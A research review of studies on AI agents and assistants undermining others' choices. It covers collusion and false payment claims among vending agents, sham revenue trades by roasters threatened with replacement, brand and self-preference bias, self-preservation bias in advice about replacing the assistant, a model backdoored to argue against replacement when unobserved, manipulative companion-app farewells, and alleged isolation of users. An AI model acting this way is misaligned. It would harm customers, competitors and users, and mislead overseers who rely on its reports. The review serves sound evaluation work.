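Li and colleagues cite research that found collusion in simulated markets where software sets the prices. In a 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues found it among Q-learning agents, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found it among language models that could see each other's prices. Li and colleagues also cite *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a 2026 paper by Keppo and colleagues, which found that such collusion weakens when the agents differ in ways typical of real deployments. Cartels still formed in Arena rounds, which mix models from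 different companies, but those agents could email each other.

### What 2,583 emails contained

Most of the Arena evidence is striking examples that Andon Labs picked out of very long transcripts. Li and colleagues instead classified all 2,583 emails between agents in 20 runs covering 13 models. Petersson is one of the four authors, so the study isn't independent of Andon Labs.

An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each email with the models' names hidden. It flagged threats, manipulation, false claims, and open or tacit attempts to coordinate prices or divide the market. A program then compared factual claims with the simulator's records. Finally, a judge checked summaries of the sender's reasoning for signs of intent.

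The process labelled 12.6% of emails as misaligned. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs, and in about three-quarters of cases where a particular model ran a business for a year. When Li and colleagues repeated the whole process with judges from Google and OpenAI, they got 11.5% and 10.4%. All three judges flagged only 7.4% of emails, and at least one flagged 16.6%.

The judges probably missed some misaligned emails. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand and considered seven of them misaligned. The main judge caught only four of those seven and wrongly flagged one of the other 43.

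About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion. Almost all the false claims were about the past, mostly that the sender had made a payment or delivered goods. An agent could have checked every false payment claim against its bank record, and in 73% of those cases it had looked at the record within the previous simulated day. Yet the judge found no stated intention to mislead behind the 131 false-claim emails for which it had a summary of the agent's reasoning. It found such an intention behind 33 of the 87 other misaligned emails, mostly those about collusion. The true numbers may be higher, because the judge saw only summaries.

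The false claims may therefore include many mistakes. But the agents could carry out what they proposed. When they promised a transfer of money or goods in a misaligned email, they made it 57% of the time, compared with 32% for neutral emails.

Li and colleagues also looked at the circumstances in which agents sent misaligned emails:

| Circumstance | Association with misaligned emails | Reliability |
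|---|---|---|
| Recent misaligned email from the same counterparty | Odds 1.65 times as high | Held up in every check |
| Low stock | Odds 1.58 times as high | Weaker, and possibly zero, with either of the other two judges |
| Each further 30 days of the simulated year | Odds about 10% lower | Also held when comparing an agent with itself |
| Falling revenue | None found | Based on only 196 emails |
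| Models from the same company | None found | The OpenAI judge's labels did show one |

Multiplying the odds by 1.65 would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The link with a counterparty's conduct suggests that a model's behaviour with one set of agents may not predict its behaviour with another very well. In an analysis that Li and colleagues call exploratory, the link with low stock came mainly from manipulation rather than false claims. An agent with an empty machine depends on others for supplies, so it has more to gain from pressuring them, but it may also simply be busier and more careless.

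More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, and strong models didn't single out weak ones. Li and colleagues measured capability by profit in the single-player test. They compared only 12 models, so they could have missed a moderate link.

In the podcast, Petersson said that among recent models "it's really only Claude" that behaves badly. Li and colleagues found much smaller differences between companies. On average, Anthropic's models sent misaligned emails 15% of the time, Google's 12% and OpenAI's 11%, and versions from the same company differed far more than these averages did. But Petersson was talking about planned lies and cartels, while most of the misaligned emails Li and colleagues counted contained false statements about past payments and deliveries.

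Few of these categories measure erosion directly. A false claim such as "I paid you on Tuesday" can leave everyone's alternatives unchanged. Collusion does worsen customers' alternatives, but the label applies to the proposal, so an email that everyone ignores counts as much as one that leads every business on the street to raise its prices. Setting prices alone never counts as misaligned, which is reasonable for judging emails but excludes some of the tacit collusion that concerns pricing researchers. A helpful-sounding referral to an expensive supplier could also go unlabeled if every statement in it is true.

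The simulator's records would allow a more direct measure. An investigator could find, for each customer, the lowest price for the drink at any other machine that had it in stock and, for each competitor, the lowest price that any supplier it knew of would accept. If these prices rise after an agent's message but stay lower in similar runs without it, the agent has probably worsened someone's choices, even if the message was polite.

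### Sham sales in a coffee market

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) uses a market with more kinds of business. AI agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. In the main test, they try only to maximise their net income. No model under test ever traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message.

This differs sharply from the Arena, but the comparison doesn't show why. The CoffeeBench models are newer, the instructions in the main test don't threaten the losers, and the markets work differently.

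Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the most money, partly by bargaining hard. It paid farmers about $4 a kilo, while other models paid $5–7. Farmers had only two roasters to sell to, and Sugiura and colleagues describe Sonnet's advantage as largely a transfer from the farms. Sonnet exploited the farmers' poor alternatives, but nothing suggests it made those alternatives worse.

Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters, in 30-day runs, that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue, and that how they did so was up to them. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at a hugely inflated price, so that both could record the revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of GPT-6 Astra each agreed to such trades in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time.

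When the target was net income instead, the trick depended on an accounting rule that let each roaster record its sale as profit while the overpriced coffee it had bought stayed on its books at full price. In one run, two copies of GPT-6 Astra sold each other a kilo of green beans for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. One of them then turned down orders from both retailers, because roasting would have used up the expensive beans first. The retailers had only one other roaster to buy from, so the scheme worsened their choices even though it wasn't aimed at them.

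To test whether the score was driving the trades, Sugiura and colleagues changed how they calculated it. They marked leftover stock down to market prices at the end, so the trades no longer raised the score. Across all four rival models, the number of runs with inflated trades fell from 6 of 12 to 1 of 12. This is the kind of evidence needed to say that conduct was pursued. But under the new rule, the two copies of GPT-6 Astra stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule would accept, so the retailers again lost a source of supply.

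Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then tried to reach their targets by legitimate means, such as selling below cost.

### From competitors to the principal

The vending agents mostly harmed outsiders to benefit the business they ran. The joinery's assistant would do something similar if it lied to a timber merchant about a competing quote. That would be dishonest, but it would save the joinery money and leave its alternatives to the assistant intact. To worsen those alternatives, the assistant would have to act against the firm it works for.

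A model might treat competitors in the Arena ruthlessly because it is serving its principal, the machine's owner. If so, we could infer little from its conduct there about how it would treat the joinery, which is the assistant's principal. But the model might instead do whatever raises its score, regardless of who gets hurt. The joinery would then have more to worry about, because under a renewal score it is also the customer whose payments raise the score, whereas in the Arena those payments come from buyers who don't own the machine.

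CoffeeBench offers some evidence for the second explanation. Sham sales give a board a false picture of its own company, so GPT-6 Astra was misleading the people it supposedly worked for. But its prompt described profit and the health of the balance sheet as irrelevant, and an agent could take that as permission to record sham sales.

An Arena agent reads its goal in the prompt and can work out that it would benefit if a competitor's costs rose, whereas training on renewals can create a similar incentive without a stated goal. The simulations show that current models can find these tactics when given a goal, but not that training on renewals would produce them.

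### The objection that it is only a game

A model that forms a cartel in a simulation might never do so in a real shop, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Nobody lost money in these simulations. In some versions of the vending test, models were told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance, and the prompt Anthropic quotes included a threat to shut down the losers.

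The models' reasoning gives this objection some support. Fable 5 considered withholding payment from customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". In Latent Space's interview, Andon Labs' other co-founder, Axel Backlund, says that models misbehaved more when the company told them that they were in a simulation and their actions affected nobody. If believing that nobody gets hurt makes a model behave worse, its rate of misconduct in a simulation it recognises may overstate how often it would misbehave in a real business.

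Poker players have all agreed to a game that includes bluffing, but Li and colleagues found no mention of deception or collusion, for or against, in the Arena instructions they could read. Fable 5 didn't treat price-fixing as an accepted move either. It called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", though later in the same run it considered proposing it with "plausible deniability". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, and it would have had no reason to refuse if it believed nothing in the game mattered. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 decides what conduct to refuse based on how easily someone could detect it, but cautions against reading too much into one test.

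Petersson accepts that nobody worries when a person kills someone in a video game, because people can tell games from real life. He isn't sure that models can, and wouldn't want to rely on it. Backlund adds that developers train models in many simulations designed to seem real, so a model in a real shop may conclude that it is in another simulation. Petersson also expects many businesses to write their own aggressive prompts, and doubts that a model should misbehave just because it is instructed to be aggressive.

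According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of the broken truces and invented supplier quotes. Both findings can be correct if the model is honest in conversations and standard audits but behaves differently when it has competitors and a profit target.

Andon Labs has also varied the prompt. Petersson says that models stop misbehaving when told they will be scored only on ethics, and that prompts between that and "prioritise profit" produce intermediate amounts of misconduct. This shows that the instructions matter, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of being told to behave well.

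A tester could separate these explanations by keeping the game the same and changing only the incentives. Suppose the simulator assigns each customer to a machine at random, scores each agent only on its own profit, and tells the agents both facts. A competitor's costs would then have no effect on any other agent's score. An agent that still steered competitors to expensive suppliers would have nothing to gain from it, so it might be acting out the part of a ruthless shopkeeper.

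## What assistants say about their rivals and their replacement

The vending agents mostly harmed other businesses. An assistant that advises its principal can instead lead the principal to think less of an alternative, without changing the alternative itself. The joinery's assistant would do this if it wrongly said that the rival mishandles tax.

Omitting a rival can have the same effect. Suppose the owner has never heard of the rival and asks the assistant what else is on the market. If the assistant leaves it out, the best alternative the owner knows of is the freelance bookkeeper, worth £550 after switching costs. The assistant's margin then looks like £350 a month, when it would have been £250 if the assistant had answered honestly.

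Boasting is dishonest, but it isn't erosion. An assistant that overstates its own value by £100 also produces an apparent margin of £350, but the owner's estimate of the rival doesn't change. Boasting and disparagement both put the maker's product on top, so a tester who asks only which product is better can't tell them apart. The tester has to ask for a separate rating of each product.

### Counting answers that favour the maker

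*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides an early measurement. It used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six manipulative patterns, including brand bias, in which an answer makes the chatbot's company, model or product "seem better in any way", potentially at competitors' expense. The prompts for this pattern asked about the quality of chatbots and AI companies, such as which chatbot was the best available. Brand bias appeared in 29% of answers on average, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4.

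Three of the tested models also served as judges. They agreed with human annotators about brand bias 79–88% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most answers showed no bias. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.44–0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini's answers than the other two judges were.

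The definition of bias is broad enough to cover true statements, so an answer that put GPT-4 first could count as biased even if GPT-4 was the best chatbot available. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but counting a model's answers can't show whether its makers designed it to give them. They also wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, and collected one answer to each.

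In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request, so a single answer is weak evidence of what an assistant recommends. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of its answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews.

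DarkBench also doesn't measure whether users notice the manipulation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, criticise it for this and for relying on a model as judge. They showed 34 people pairs of answers, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted what looked like a commercial agenda, but often missed steering that resembled ordinary politeness or flattery. The joinery's owner might therefore see through a sales pitch for the assistant but still be swayed by a politely expressed doubt about the rival.

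### Telling a model that it is its rival

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and wrote one of them after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. A model with no preference would favour itself on half the words. When queried through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves on 87–98% of the words.

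GPT-4o's preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues repeated the task through the API. The website apparently starts each conversation with a hidden instruction that identifies the model as ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. When asked through the API which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered Claude 2.0. Lehr and colleagues could therefore give it any identity they liked by adding one line of instruction.

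| Instruction to GPT-4o | Words favouring GPT over Gemini | Words favouring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 51% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 94% | 91% |
| It is the competing model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched from preferring Gemini to preferring Claude when the two were compared. Its preference for Gemini over GPT only fell to near chance. The effect even appeared with Kingo, a model that Lehr and colleagues had made up.

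Because pairing words is very different from advising a customer, the researchers also asked the models to rate a job candidate, a security product and a hospital chatbot. Under its own name, GPT-4o rated a GPT-powered hospital chatbot 4.77 out of 7 for safety and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it was given the name Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12, respectively. Across the three cases, models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. The gaps were usually under a quarter of a point, and telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced them.

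Changing the name doesn't change the training data or the products. If GPT-4o favoured GPT only because its training data contained more praise of GPT, or because GPT was better, it would have kept favouring GPT whatever name it was given.

A subtler explanation is still possible. Companies routinely praise their own products, so a model trained on their writing may learn to praise whatever it speaks for. Lehr and colleagues reject the idea that the models were just playing a part, because a request for neutrality should then have changed their answers. That argument isn't conclusive, since a habit learned from sales copy might persist despite such a request. Under either explanation, the owner of the joinery would get the same slanted advice.

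### Recommending the maker's tools and paying partners

An assistant can favour its maker without mentioning a rival. When a model writes software that needs an outside service, such as storage or translation, it often picks the provider.

In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 20 tasks of this kind to ten models whose makers sell such services or have close ties to a company that does, and to three models without such ties. They measured bias as the difference between the two groups. In an invented example, if Google's model chose Google's services 60% of the time and the unaffiliated models chose them 45% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

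The subtraction is needed because some providers appear often in every model's output. In *The Invisible Hand* (2025), for example, seven models used Google's services in more than 78% of the speech-recognition code they wrote.

Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias towards their maker's services, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and built ten-file projects, the largest bias was 39.2 points. Catal and colleagues also checked whether a choice in the first file carried over to files that didn't depend on it. In the strongest case, the same provider appeared in 90.3% of them. This doesn't show that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model biased towards its maker's services in every file would produce the same result.

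The harm here is that switching becomes harder, since each extra service from one provider is something else to move. The preference could still be innocent, because a model may have seen more of its maker's documentation and write better code for those services. The comparison with unaffiliated models wouldn't rule this out.

When an assistant favours paid partners, it does so at the request of the company running it. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that companies' official documents mostly describe clearly labelled ads.

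In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gently instructed 23 models to favour a sponsor and gave them a choice of two flights to recommend. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

Recommending an expensive flight shows how little it takes for many models to put a company's interest before the user's, though it doesn't make the assistant harder to leave. Users can push back fairly easily. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four requests that a user could add, and the best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models. The joinery's owner could ask for a table of every product's price, export formats and tax features, which is easier to check than a verdict.

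Such advice changes what people choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to pick them than ordinary search placement did. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, the two groups did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that the persuaded readers valued their books less.

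### Advice on the assistant's own replacement

The conflict of interest is sharpest when a principal asks an assistant whether to replace it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer this question consistently. They generated 1,000 cases in which a company compares two AI systems on a few benchmarks, and the newcomer scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model answered every case twice, once as the system already in use and once as the newcomer.

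A model is consistent if it recommends the same system in both roles, whether old or new. Recommending the old one can be reasonable because the improvement may not justify the switch. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommends the system it is playing in both roles.

Random answers would give a rate of 25%. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Grok 4 Fast reached 78%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20%, and its successor, GPT-5.2, had a rate of 61%.

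Models playing the system in use often cited switching costs, operational risks or proven reliability, although none of these appeared in the cases. The same models dismissed such costs as negligible when they played the proposed replacement. One model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the new system appeared better on all four benchmarks, then planned to bring up stability and integration costs as reasons not to switch. The bias was strongest when the scores differed by less than two points and either recommendation was easy to defend.

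Some reluctance to switch is sensible, so Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the cases without a role. These neutral judges often kept the old system when the gap was small. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the neutral verdict matched the newcomer's about 87% of the time and the incumbent's only 32%. Most of the distortion therefore came from the incumbent resisting replacement. Telling this model to put the company's interests above its own reduced its self-preservation rate from 77% to 48%.

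A low rate doesn't guarantee good advice, though. In 24% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended against whichever system it was playing. When given real product names and published scores, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with weaker results. An owner who took that advice could pay to switch to a worse product.

When the trials used real model names, a preference for the same product family also appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro backed its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but backed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, despite Claude's stronger scores. A renewal score would reward this preference, because a customer who upgrades to the maker's next model is still a customer. But upgrading within a family may also be easier. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether the preference came from training data about product families or from deliberate tuning.

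Other studies have found models acting against their own shutdown or replacement as well as arguing against it, but critics attribute at least one of these results to conflicting instructions.

### A model trained to argue against replacement

A biased adviser is harder to catch if it gives fair advice whenever someone is checking. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built such an adviser to see whether auditors could detect the bias. Their version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, argues against replacing AI systems when its instructions indicate that nobody reviews its answers, and otherwise helps with the replacement. Its objections include transition risks, sunk costs and the loss of institutional memory, all of which a careful human adviser might raise.

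In one training example, an executive who has to cut costs wants help announcing the end of an AI documentation tool that costs $95,000 a year. The fair answer tidies up the announcement, while the biased answer rewrites it to argue for reconsidering the decision. It claims that engineers would spend 8–12 hours a week writing documentation by hand, which would cost $3,200–4,800 a week, or about $180,000 a year.

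The executive supplied none of these figures. The weekly ones imply an engineer costs $400 an hour. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $42,000–62,000 a year, and dropping the tool would save money.

Kane and colleagues compared this model with a control that always gave fair advice. They tried ten ways of getting each model to reveal the behaviour, such as writing the start of its answer for it, and generated 100 answers with each. The two models' answers indicated the behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

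A little extra training did separate the two models. Kane and colleagues trained both on 450 blatant examples of arguing against replacement, but let only a small share of each model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) change. When that share was 5%, the model that already had the hidden habit began to show it in ordinary conversation sooner than the control. When all the parameters can change, any model learns the behaviour quickly and the difference tends to disappear.

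An auditor must already suspect the behaviour to write the examples this method requires, and must have permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses real cases, and it doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour.

Bias that appears in everyday answers is much easier to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including subtle self-promotion, and not to admit it. An AI investigator reliably identified the self-promotion just by chatting with the models, though its success rate across all 14 behaviours was only 35.5%.

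Nobody reviews what the joinery's assistant tells the owner, which is close to the conditions that Kane and colleagues' model responded to. However, both teams directly trained their models to behave in the unwanted way. The models are useful for testing auditors, but they don't show that rewarding renewals would produce the same behaviour.

### Telling bias from fair advice

An assistant may also speak poorly of a rival because it has read little about that rival. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from fictional brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that the same web page ranked lower in AI search under an invented brand name than under its real one. A newly launched bookkeeping product would probably do badly with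 any company's assistant.

Different comparisons can test this and the other innocent explanations.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The training data are full of the maker's claims | Ask the assistant again under another product's name | It still prefers the maker's product |
| Models favour well-known brands | Ask models from other makers, then swap the names on the product descriptions | Other models agree, and the preference follows the famous name |
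| The maker's product is better | Run both products on the same original invoices and have an accountant mark the results without knowing which is which | The marks match the assistant's ranking |
| Moving is risky | Ask about the same move with the assistant as the newcomer, and get an independent quote | The warning stays the same and fits the quote |

If the maker's product is better, or moving is risky, an assistant that says so is giving accurate advice. Suppose the owner expects the move to the rival to cost £50 a month, and the assistant correctly says £150. The owner's estimate of the net outside option falls from £750 to £650, but the lower figure is correct and the firm has lost nothing. If the assistant says £250 instead, the estimate falls to £550, and £100 of that £200 fall is erosion.

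The explanations based on training data are innocent in a weaker sense, because an owner who wrongly avoids a good rival is worse off even if the assistant was only repeating what it had read. The harm would be by-product erosion, as long as the assistant would have given the same advice whatever its training rewarded.

An assistant's warning about switching to another system can also be accurate because of damage the assistant has already done. If it has filed two years of invoices under codes that nobody else can read, it can truthfully tell the owner that switching would be expensive. A quote for the move would match the warning, and an investigator would have to look at the ledgers to find out why the price is so high.

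## How companion chatbots treat leaving and other relationships

People talk to companion chatbots for friendship, romance or comfort. These chatbots compete mostly with other people, whereas the joinery's assistant competes with other software, a freelancer and a spreadsheet. Someone who gives up a companion chatbot might phone a sister, go to the pub or spend the evening alone, and their outside option is the best of these. Much of the switching cost is distress, because leaving can feel like hurting or losing a friend.

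A companion chatbot can worsen a user's alternatives by making it painful to leave, or by weakening the user's ties to friends and family. Researchers have tested painful goodbyes in experiments. The evidence on weakened ties comes mostly from lawsuits, surveys and donated conversations, and is much harder to interpret.

### Six replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and about 12% of those with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply before they do.

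De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They held 200 conversations on each app, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges the user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two researchers checked the app's reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish. The average across all six apps was 31%, or 37% excluding Flourish.

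The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a friendly farewell or one of the tactics. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using a fictional app, saw one of the replies, and rated their intention to stop using it from 0 to 100.

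| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the reply | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
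| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" (first experiment) | – | 16 seconds | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. Fear of missing out worked best, and in a further experiment it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after 15 minutes. Much of its effect came from curiosity, not enjoyment. Some of the other replies made people angry enough to write back. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to go. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop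 existing lol", but many were polite, even to the character that had grabbed them.

The most effective tactic may exaggerate the value of staying, as boasting does, but it doesn't make the user's alternatives worse, so it isn't really erosion. "I exist solely for you" is different because it adds distress to leaving, which makes it harder to switch. Even then, the experiment measured a delay of less than a minute at the end of one chat, which is far from keeping someone who wants to give up the app for good.

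### Whether the tactics pay

Whether a tactic raises a score depends on what the maker counts. Grabbing the user's arm added 47 seconds to the conversation, so it would raise a score based on minutes. But it also raised people's intention to quit from 46 to 74 and made them much more likely to say they would warn others about the app, so it might lower a score based on renewals. Appealing to users' fear of missing out kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit, their willingness to criticise the app or their view of its legal liability.

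The evidence for these drawbacks is what people said they would do about a fictional app. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might be moved by a plea that someone new to it would find creepy.

The audit gives some reason to doubt that the apps learned these replies by maximising time after a goodbye. If they had, fear of missing out should have been the most common tactic, yet it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. The two most common tactics, premature exit and emotional neglect, kept people for the shortest time. This is weak evidence, because real users may respond differently from paid participants and training doesn't always find the best tactic. Another plausible source is romantic fiction. Several of these apps offer fictional characters, and a model trained on many love stories could imitate a clingy lover without being rewarded for it.

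Flourish used none of the tactics, which De Freitas and colleagues see as support for the view that an app's purpose affects its behavior. At the time, Flourish sold no premium extras and belonged to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It was also a mental health product, so its makers had other reasons to avoid guilt trips. Advertising income doesn't explain the differences among the other five apps very well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but Chai used the tactics least often of the five.

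A companion chatbot's maker can also give the relationship an easy ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet that died if its owner neglected it, but that sometimes grew up, found a partner and moved out if it was well kept.

### Allegations that ChatGPT isolated users

In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of people who died by suicide or suffered severe delusions after using ChatGPT. One concerns Zane Shamblin, who died at 23. Landymore's *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family* describes the allegations, drawing partly on reporting by TechCrunch.

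According to the lawsuit, Shamblin had stopped answering his parents' calls because he was stressed about finding a job. ChatGPT allegedly assured him this was right and suggested putting his phone on Do Not Disturb. When he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, it told him "you don't owe anyone your presence". After his parents requested a welfare check, it allegedly called their actions "violating", encouraged him not to reply, and told him it would be there for him.

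If the account is accurate, these messages are much closer to erosion than any of the farewells are, because they weakened his ties to his family and offered ChatGPT as the substitute. They resemble a case Hill and Valentino-DeVries described, in which ChatGPT discouraged a teenager from telling his family about his plans. But Shamblin had begun to withdraw before ChatGPT's messages endorsed it, so a model that endorses whatever the user is already doing could have written the same messages without any tendency to isolate people.

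A tester could separate these explanations by reversing the user's plans, so that the user says they want to delete the app and spend their evenings with friends. A model that merely flatters should approve of that too, while one that has learned to isolate people should argue against it.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) interviews Meetali Jain, a lawyer who has sued OpenAI and Character.AI. Jain estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they blame on chatbots, including withdrawal from real-life relationships. People who contact a lawyer are not a representative sample of users, so the figure can't show how common these harms are.

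OpenAI told the Bureau that the cases were "incredibly heartbreaking". It said it had worked with mental health clinicians to keep improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, calm sensitive conversations and "guide people toward real-world support". Character.AI said it had settled all claims in families' lawsuits over alleged injuries to minors, though a settlement doesn't establish whether the claims were true.

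The litigation against OpenAI was still growing in October 2026. Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law (2026), announced three new lawsuits in San Francisco on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse the company of various illegal activities, and many of the accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta. The claim that ChatGPT isolated its users remains an allegation.

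### How often chatbots put themselves above people

Lawsuits involve the worst cases, but a benchmark can measure how several models reply to the same messages. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one called *INTIMA*. They used Reddit posts to define 31 kinds of companionship-seeking behaviour, then had language models write 368 messages from the definitions. In one message, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Kaffee and colleagues collected one reply to each message from Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They then used another model, Qwen-3, to rate each reply for traits that encourage companionship and traits that set boundaries.

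Encouraging traits, such as flattery and human-like expressions of feeling, were more common than boundary-setting ones in all four models. But isolation, which Kaffee and colleagues define as presenting the AI as superior to people, was the rarest of the encouraging traits, and Qwen-3 usually rated the cases it found as low or medium. Some replies did the opposite. Claude, for example, encouraged the grateful user to nurture their human relationships as well, which helps preserve those relationships as an alternative to the chatbot.

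The isolating replies were concentrated in answers to vulnerable users and to users who described an intimate relationship with the chatbot. Such replies could harm these users most, so an average over all 368 messages understates the risk to them. The benchmark tests general-purpose models with single messages, whereas the conduct alleged in the Shamblin case developed over weeks. Qwen-3's ratings may also contain errors.

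In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 transcripts of real conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were only role-play. Signs of emotional overreliance appeared in 63% of the transcripts. Most signs were fairly mild, such as treating the companion as a real person or confiding in it about private life. Harms linked to the relationship with the AI appeared in 10.5%.

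Signs that a companion was replacing other people were much rarer. In five transcripts, users indicated that they had no need to talk to others, and the researchers found a displaced relationship in only one. However, half of the chat histories with usable dates covered less than three hours, which is too short for anyone to drift away from their friends. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for signs of reliance in what users wrote, so a companion's criticism of a user's friends would not have counted unless the user's own messages showed an effect.

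They then tested whether three open-source models could find the same signs automatically. The models did well on most of them, but missed every message in which a user indicated no need for other people. There were only five such messages, so that result may not hold elsewhere. Still, a company couldn't assume that a detector that was good at identifying affection or distress would also identify isolation.

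### Companions and time with other people

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect in users' lives. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. At the follow-up, participants also reported how much time they spent with others in person.

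More engaged users spent less time with other people, with standardised coefficients from −0.14 to −0.17 depending on the measure of engagement. A coefficient of −0.17 means that someone whose engagement is one standard deviation above average is expected to spend 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. If that standard deviation were, for example, ten hours a week, the difference would be 1.7 hours. People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being, but the estimated effect of engagement on well-being through reduced time with others was small, at about −0.02.

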